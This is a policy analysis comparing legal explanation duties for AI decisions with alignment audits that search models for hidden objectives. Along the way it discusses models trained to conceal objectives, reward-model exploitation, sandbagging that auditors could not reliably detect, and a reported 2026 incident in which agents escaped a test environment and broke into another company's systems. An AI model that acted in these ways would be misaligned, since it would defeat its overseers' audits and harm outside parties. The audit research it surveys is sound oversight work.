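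In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests on the other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). The tests covered behaviour including sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to support misuse. Each company could therefore report problems that the other had missed or played down, although both develop models and have similar commercial interests.

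### An audit beside a credit notice

An alignment audit differs from the explanations that lenders and deployers owe in almost every practical respect:

| | US credit notice | Article 86 explanation | Alignment audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which factors mattered most in this refusal? | What part did the AI system play, and what were the main elements of the decision? | Is the model's behaviour directed at something its developer did not intend? |
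| Unit of analysis | One application | One decision | One model in many situations |
| Recipient | The applicant | The person affected | The developer, and sometimes a regulator or the public |
| Access needed | The application and the scoring model | The case file and the system's output | The model's replies, and often its training data and activations |
| Cost | Very low per notice, once the lender has a validated method | Some staff time per request | Expert time and computing for each new model |
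| Test of correctness | Did the lender use these factors, and has it included every principal reason? | The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", with no technical standard | For a planted objective, the known answer; otherwise, whether the finding predicts new behaviour |

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to loan assessments that reach a firm conclusion. A language model trained with it starts refusing borderline applicants instead of referring them to a loan officer. One of these applicants receives a notice that cites high card debt and a missed payment. The notice is accurate, because the model relied on both and would have approved the applicant without them.

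The bank could send thousands of such notices without discovering the problem, because each notice covers the factors in one application and the problem is how the model handles borderline cases in general. The same model might also give overconfident summaries of medical records, for which nobody would send a credit notice. An auditor who discovered that the model's behaviour was directed at high scores could connect the two problems and predict where else it might cause trouble. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the auditors likewise had to find what connected chocolate, decimal places and voting.

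The audit would be of little use to the applicant. It could show that the model refuses people too readily, but not whether a loan officer would have approved this person. It would not help them see that they should reduce their card debt or that the missed payment belonged to someone else. The bank would need to examine their application to answer those questions, even if it knew everything about the model's objective.

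The audit might still lead the bank to reopen the case. If an auditor showed that the model mishandled borderline applications, the bank could find everyone affected and have an officer review their cases. Without the individual records, it would not know whom to contact.

### What a clean audit is worth

If an audit finds no hidden objective, the model may not have one, or the auditors may have missed it. How reassuring the result is depends on how often the audit catches models that do have one. Let *p* be the probability that the model has a hidden objective before the audit, and *d* the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is:

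*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 10%. With the 42% success rate of Anthropic's pooled agents, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 6%. With the single agent's rate of 13%, it stays near 9%. An audit would have to catch about 91% of hidden objectives for a clean result to lower the probability to 1%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the right starting probability for a commercial model.

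These success rates may overstate how well audits would work in practice. AuditBench cites evidence that the kind of narrow training it used alters a small, interpretable part of a model. An objective that emerged gradually throughout training might be more diffuse and harder to find. Auditors of planted objectives also know that there is something to find. And an agent that gets ten guesses may include the right answer without being able to tell which guess is right.

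Planted objectives could be harder to find in other ways. Researchers often train models with planted objectives to resist questioning, while a model that developed an objective by accident might not have had such training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors spent up to 240 person-hours on five models and still could not reliably distinguish those that concealed their abilities from harmless ones.

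A positive finding is usually more informative than a clean result, because auditors can test it. If they conclude that a model exploits errors in reward models, they can tell the model about a new error and see whether its behaviour changes. A different objective might still fit all the results, and the auditors would then need a test that distinguishes the two.

### What an outside reviewer could check

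Because the replicated model is public, an outside reviewer with enough computing power can download it, repeat the search for the suspicious feature and test whether the feature causes the behaviour. AuditBench's models and agent are public too, so a company selling an auditing tool could use them to show how its tool performs.

Lan and colleagues suggest checks for claims about a model's internals. Applied to the feature in the replicated model, they would include:

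- looking for it in conversations that the researchers did not use to find it;
- running the same search on a model without the hidden objective, to see whether a similar feature appears there;
- suppressing the feature and measuring whether the model exploits fewer errors;
- reporting the cases in which the model exploited an error but the feature stayed inactive.

If suppressing the feature halved the number of unnecessary decimals but did not change film recommendations, the feature would explain only part of the behaviour. A reviewer should then reject the claim that it represents the entire objective. Lan and colleagues also want reviewers to record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If a later study found a fault in the autoencoder, others could see which audit findings the fault affected.

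Outsiders can't run most of these checks on a proprietary model. Goyal and colleagues studied how much access auditors need by training small neural networks to perform three kinds of audit with different amounts of access, data and computing. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups, more data and computing helped more than access to the model's internals. A reviewer could therefore look for racial disparities in a lender's decisions without seeing inside its model.

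Access was decisive for a different task, detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or swapped in its answer to another input. This matters for any audit in which the developer runs the model and hands over the answers. Access to a single hidden layer gave most of the benefit in detecting lies by four large language models, so a developer might not need to reveal everything.

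These results apply only partly to a search for hidden objectives. The tests of group differences and swapped answers used small models. In every test, the auditing network learned from labelled examples, such as answers the researchers knew were lies. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such examples.

Developers can restrict outside investigators even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers could therefore examine records of what the agents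 had done, but could not test an explanation for that behavior by running the same model in a new situation.

### Why developers run these audits

In its publications, Anthropic gives practical and scientific reasons for its audits. The company says the audit of Claude Opus 4 gave it and the public a deeper understanding of that model's alignment than they had of any earlier model's. It built the automated agents because human audits take a long time and are hard to validate.

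Treutlein and colleagues describe a more specific concern. Anthropic uses Claude to write research code, generate training data and assess new models, so a model that sabotaged this work could make its successors less safe. The company's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* cites audits of several Claude models as evidence that they are unlikely to sabotage it. AuditBench, some of whose researchers work at Anthropic, cites the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves to explain why auditing matters.

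None of these accounts gives a legal duty as the reason for an audit. That is only moderate evidence that the law played no part, because researchers have little reason to discuss compliance in a technical paper. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 after the EU's duties for the most capable models began to apply, and could use the audits of both in its reports to the AI Office. An audit that began as voluntary research can become part of a company's legal compliance even if the auditors' work doesn't change.

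## Does compliance spending favour explanations for users over audits of models?

US lenders write refusal notices because the law requires them to, whereas Anthropic did not cite a legal duty when it audited its models. This contrast fits the claim that compliance spending goes to justifications for users. The table compares what the four bodies of law require, with two rows for the AI Act's high-risk rules because they cover both explanations for individuals and documentation for authorities.

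| Law | Who can demand an explanation | Subject | Form | Who can check it | Cheapest method likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | Anyone a lender refuses | One refusal | A short list of the principal reasons | Regulators and courts | Points from a scorecard, or a validated feature attribution |
| GDPR | Anyone subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects, on request | One decision | A concise account of the procedure actually applied | Data protection authorities and courts | A list of the data used and a counterfactual |
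| AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone who considers that a decision based on a high-risk system harms them | One decision | A clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Authorities and courts, without a technical standard | A letter written from the case file |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Authorities | One system | Technical documentation | The provider, then authorities if they ask | Design records, test results and attributions for many cases |
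| Duties on the most capable models | The AI Office or a state office | One model | A risk report or safety framework | The AI Office, outside evaluators and, in Illinois, auditors | Behavioural tests |

The last column is a judgement about what would probably satisfy each duty today, because courts and regulators have tested few of them. A company can probably meet the three duties to individuals without looking inside a neural network. Only the duties on the most capable models require tests of what a model tends to do.

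### The argument

The case for the claim has five premises:

1. Companies buy what someone can force them to provide.
2. Most rights to an explanation belong to individuals and concern single decisions.
3. These explanations contain little, because they must be short and companies may withhold trade secrets.
4. Post-hoc methods can produce them cheaply.
5. The tools that companies buy for this purpose reveal little about a model's objective.

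If all five hold, most companies can comply fully without looking for unintended objectives, so they have no legal reason to pay for the search.

### Why companies buy explanations

Hamburg's fine and the alleged fall in demand for fair-lending analysis in the US suggest that enforcement affects some spending. But companies also use explanation tools when no law requires them to.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance who did not yet use explanation tools. The researchers asked the others, who came from companies, universities and non-profits, which explanations their organisations used and who read them.

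The paper lists eight examples of explanations in use. The engineers who built the models read them in five cases, and loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. One organisation helped financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. Analysts there reviewed Shapley values before launch to check whether the model used the same inputs as a person would. The organisation hoped to show these explanations to the people affected eventually, but had not done so.

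The interviewees had practical reasons for keeping explanations internal. Some explanations took too long to compute for a waiting customer, and some could leak private data. Others reflected accidental correlations, so an expert had to check them first.

These findings contradict the idea that laws simply make companies buy explanations for customers. But some of the internal work was also done to comply with regulation. Data scientists in finance said that regulation required an internal audit of every model before deployment, and they wanted explanation tools to help with it. They cited the 2011 guidance on model risk, which US agencies replaced in April 2026. In this case, regulation led companies to examine whole models, though to check that they were sound, not to look for hidden objectives.

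The interviews also predate the AI Act and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, and took place when the GDPR had only recently come into force. Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Newer interviews had similar results. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work with models that process text. Most wanted to justify a model's output, usually so that users or clients would trust it. Four gave debugging as a motive, and one gave compliance with regulations. Seven, including some in finance and medicine, said explanation was a main requirement in their projects.

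One mention of compliance among 15 interviewees is weak evidence that compliance rarely matters. Even if the interviewees had been a random sample, the true share who would mention it could be about 30%. Those who mentioned clients' trust may also work for clients who worry about the law.

Companies also have commercial motives for explaining AI systems. *Questioning the AI* (2020), which drew on interviews with people who design AI products, reports that product teams often worried that users would trust an AI system too little, and sought explanations to encourage adoption. Law matters more to the practitioners in *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025), a small interview study of AI tools that produce design documents in safety-critical industries. They said that unexplained output made compliance harder and forced them to check the output by hand.

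Legal enforcement explains some purchases, probably more of them in regulated industries, but companies without a legal duty also want explanations that reassure users.

### Individual rights and whole models

Three of the five rows in the table support the premise that explanation rights belong to individuals and concern single decisions. Explanation duties also reach far more companies. Thousands of lenders must send notices, while the EU Code's safety chapter is meant for only a handful of developers.

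However, the number of companies is a poor guide to total spending, because a few rich developers could spend as much on evaluations as an entire industry spends on notices. To use invented figures, if 5,000 lenders each spent $100,000 a year on explaining refusals, and ten developers each spent $50 million a year on the evaluations that the Code requires, each group would spend $500 million a year.

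The premise therefore describes lenders well and developers of the most capable models badly, because those developers mainly report to regulators about whole models.

### Short explanations

The length of an explanation to an applicant doesn't limit how much the company has to find out. A one-line reason such as "card utilisation" may require months of validation. Trade secret protection under the GDPR doesn't remove that work either, because an authority or court can still see what the company withholds from the applicant.

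People might also prefer a short statement about an audit. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar et al., 2025) reports that users in design studies tend not to want detailed technical explanations. They care more about whether a company uses a model, what data it uses and whether a third party has audited it. A law could require a one-sentence statement about the audit, and the company would have to pay for an audit to write it truthfully. None of the individual rights in the table clearly requires such a statement today, although BEUC's reading of Article 86 comes close.

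Brevity thus supports the argument less than it first seems to. The content the law requires matters more, and existing rights concern the decision.

### How cheap compliance is

Once a lender has a working explanation tool, each further explanation costs very little. The expensive part is showing that the tool is accurate and that its output suits the reader. How much a company must show depends on what authorities will accept. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi et al., 2025), a guide from Canada's Vector Institute, notes that few regulations define a sufficient explanation and most do not specify how to evaluate one. Some practitioners whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed struggled to work out what the AI Act required of them and wanted precise specifications.

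Nahar and colleagues tested what happens when developers have to follow a written policy on explanations. Their 194 participants were students in a graduate course on machine learning and software engineering. Each spent about eight hours designing explanations for a hypothetical device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy. Nurses or volunteers would use the device, and patients might receive a printed handout.

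In the first experiment, some participants received a one-sentence policy and others a detailed list of requirements. The researchers also varied the stated purpose of the policy. Neither the level of detail nor the stated purpose made much difference, and participants often ignored the policy. In the second experiment, stricter enforcement led participants to meet more of the formal requirements, but their explanations still relied on medical jargon or made sense mainly to other developers.

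Most participants could easily produce technical explanations with software. Explaining a result to a nurse or patient was much harder, and a company that only wants to satisfy a checklist may not pay for that work. The participants were students with little training in designing explanations for the public and no access to clinical experts, so a medical company would probably do better. Still, the experiment suggests that compliance spending can produce documents that help neither the people affected nor anyone auditing the model.

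Post-hoc methods are a cheap way to meet legal requirements if authorities check only whether an explanation exists and reads well. They cost much more if authorities check whether it is accurate or useful. The legal experts whom State and colleagues consulted were not satisfied with the explanations they saw, so companies cannot assume that the output of a standard program will be enough.

### What the tools reveal about objectives

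Explanation tools can reveal that a model has learned something its developer did not intend. One organisation in the study by Bhatt and colleagues trained models to recognise drivers' facial expressions. Its engineers used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. They found that a model for detecting raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile.

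This is a small version of an auditor's problem. The developer wanted a cheek detector but got something closer to a smile detector. The engineers could recognise the fault because they knew where the model should look. They could inspect the heatmaps for one video, but had no useful way to combine heatmaps from 100 million frames, because the same pixel position shows different things in different frames.

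None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed used methods that explain a model as a whole, except in research. In the newer interviews, all the industry practitioners used SHAP, LIME or both, and some found that such methods needed too much computing to be practical for large language models. Even with enough computing, a list of influential words in one prompt would not show what connects a model's behaviour across thousands of prompts, which is what the teams in the audit by Marks and colleagues had to find.

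The premise that these tools reveal little about a model's objectives is therefore well supported for language models. It is weaker for image classifiers and credit models with narrow tasks, where one attribution may expose a shortcut the developer can recognise.

### Whether the law moved research

Spending can also influence what researchers study. Several papers credit the law with much of the growth in explanation research. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulations such as the GDPR brought the field to prominence and led to exponential growth in explanation methods. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) analysed the keywords of published papers and found that interest moved towards systems that people could interpret around 2016 and towards "explainable AI" around 2018. The paper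 notes that the GDPR took effect in 2018.

Even the rate of growth is uncertain. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) calls it exponential, citing a review of papers from 12 major conferences. That review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), found a steady increase since 2016 and states that growth was exponential at some conferences but not across its selection as a whole.

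Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. Growth outside computer science was fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The timing is weak evidence that European law drove this growth, even though the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and began applying it in 2018, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Commission had already proposed the GDPR in 2012, so there is no obvious year in which its influence should have begun. Medicine also grew substantially in all three years, and nothing in the GDPR singles out medical research.

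At the same time, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) gave researchers convenient tools to apply and criticise. In August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, issued a formal announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), inviting proposals for a large programme on explainable AI. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites an earlier survey that credits DARPA with popularising the term "XAI" among researchers.

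Jacovi found many papers by searching for terms such as "XAI" and "explainable AI". If researchers began to use DARPA's term for work they would have done anyway, the search would find more papers even if the amount of research had not increased.

DARPA started its explainable AI programme for a military reason, not to comply with a legal duty to explain. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, soldiers will need to understand and appropriately trust the machines they work with. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the intended user as an expert in the task but not in machine learning. Some of the preference for explaining AI to its users therefore came from a government that wanted soldiers to use AI well.

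To separate the law's effect from these other causes, researchers would need a comparison group. They could measure spending on explanation tools by companies that the GDPR covers and by similar companies that it does not, before and after 2018:

Effect = (covered, after − covered, before) − (not covered, after − not covered, before)

Suppose average spending rose from €2 million to €5 million at the companies covered by the law and from €2 million to €4 million at the others. The law's estimated effect would be €1 million of the €3 million increase at the covered companies. This estimate is based on the assumption that spending in both groups would have grown by the same amount without the law. It would also be too low if the law encouraged researchers to publish free tools that companies everywhere adopted. None of the publication studies makes such a comparison.

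Jacovi's collection cannot show whether EU research grants influenced the field's direction, because it records each paper's authors, venue, citations and field of study, but not who funded it.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviewed 43 articles from two conferences on AI ethics and accountability. Trust and ethical considerations were the most common reasons the articles gave for studying trustworthiness, and conformity with regulation was another. Researchers at such conferences probably emphasise ethics more than a company's compliance department would, and may mention a law only to show that their topic matters.

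The best evidence of legal influence comes from individual projects. Wachter and colleagues designed their counterfactual explanations with the GDPR in mind, and Sovrano and colleagues built their scoring method around articles of the AI Act. These examples show that law shaped some research on explanations, but not that it caused most of the field's growth.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gathered more than 18,000 papers and found that only 0.7% tested their methods on people. One might expect more such tests if duties to users had driven most of the research, but the laws do not require them. A company that buys an untested method because it looks compliant would still be acting much as the claim about compliance spending predicts.

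### Who pays for audits and interpretability

AI developers pay for much of the best-known auditing work, such as Anthropic's audits of Claude and Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini. Anthropic says it does this work for practical and scientific reasons.

Interpretability research has a wider base. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* comes from 13 institutions: 11 universities and academic institutes, Google DeepMind and a smaller company called Martian. Orgad and colleagues attribute the field's growth to a belief that understanding models will make them more reliable, efficient, safe and aligned with human values. They mention policymakers as one audience and suggest that compliance requirements may push developers to fix problems, but do not describe compliance as the field's main purpose.

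An author's employer is only a rough guide to who funds the research. Umang Bhatt, who led the 2019 interviews, worked at the University of Cambridge and the Partnership on AI, and acknowledged support from DeepMind through a research centre. University researchers may also depend on government grants, foundations or donations from investors, and these funders have their own reasons for giving.

None of these studies measures spending on audits or on explanations for users, and none separates spending that a law caused from spending that would have happened anyway. The claim that compliance spending favours explanations for users therefore rests on incentives, interviews and a few legal allegations. It is plausible for lenders, whose duties mostly concern individual refusals. For developers of the most capable models, the law now encourages audits that they also do voluntarily, so its effect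 on spending is especially hard to measure.

### How explanation work could help audits

Money spent on explaining decisions might still help auditors, because both explanations and audits need ways to test whether an explanation is faithful. In both cases, the test is to change the supposed cause and measure the result. A lender might change an input, while a researcher might suppress a feature inside a network.

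The principle transfers more easily than the software, because a program that replaces a missed payment with zero cannot suppress a feature in a language model. The testers' skills may also transfer better than the software, since someone who has learned to distrust a plausible attribution can be just as cautious about a feature labelled "deception". Spillover is most likely if a lender uses a language model to make decisions, because the lender's tests would then most closely resemble an auditor's.

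Demand for better tests of explanations already exists. The 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed considered faithfulness one of the main qualities of a useful explanation. Eleven found their current methods insufficient, and many struggled to judge an explanation's quality. If legal duties led more companies to pay for better tests, auditors could benefit even if no law mentioned them.

If authorities enforced accuracy more strictly, by asking companies to demonstrate that their post-hoc explanations met the standards already in US and EU law, some spending would move from writing letters to testing models. However, stricter enforcement mostly improved formal compliance in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. Participants there had to show that their explanations followed a written policy, but an authority that reran a lender's model would be harder to satisfy with paperwork.

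Explanations for users also deserve funding because they can help applicants correct mistakes and challenge decisions, which an audit of the model's objective would not do. A law that leads to no spending on alignment may still be a good law, and the claim about compliance spending is not a reason to repeal it.

### Displacement and false assurance

Explanation duties would harm audits if they took money or staff away from them. This is unlikely when a lender spends more on refusal notices, because the lender probably had no plans to search its models for hidden objectives. The risk is greater inside an AI developer, where the same few specialists might both run audits and prepare reports for regulators.

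Suppose a developer spends $1 million on a report to the AI Office. Of this, $300,000 pays for tests that also help its auditors, but the report takes staff away from $200,000 worth of audits, so auditing gains a net $100,000. If the report mostly summarised old tests, the useful part might fall to $50,000, and auditing would lose a net $150,000. The result depends on how much new testing the regulator requires. None of the studies estimates how much reporting money goes to tests that help auditors, or the value of the audits that reporting displaces.

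Researchers could also move from studying models' internals to working on explanations for users, if universities hire for that expertise because companies want it. But the same demand could attract people who would not otherwise have studied explanation. The publication counts do not show which is happening.

False assurance is a more immediate danger, because a company can spend nothing on audits and still believe it understands its model. Ramachandram and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations can mislead people and make them inappropriately confident in opaque systems. Even data scientists often trusted explanation tools too much and misused them, according to earlier research cited in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommendation systems.

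The way companies choose their tools can make this worse. Many organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study treated experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation. One found that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition, but continued to use Shapley values. That choice may have been sensible, because LIME can be unstable. But an explanation that surprises an expert may also be accurate. If a lending model gives higher scores to applications written the way solvent people write, a faithful explanation would identify the applicant's writing style as a factor. A bank that expected to see income and debt might reject that explanation as a fault in the tool.
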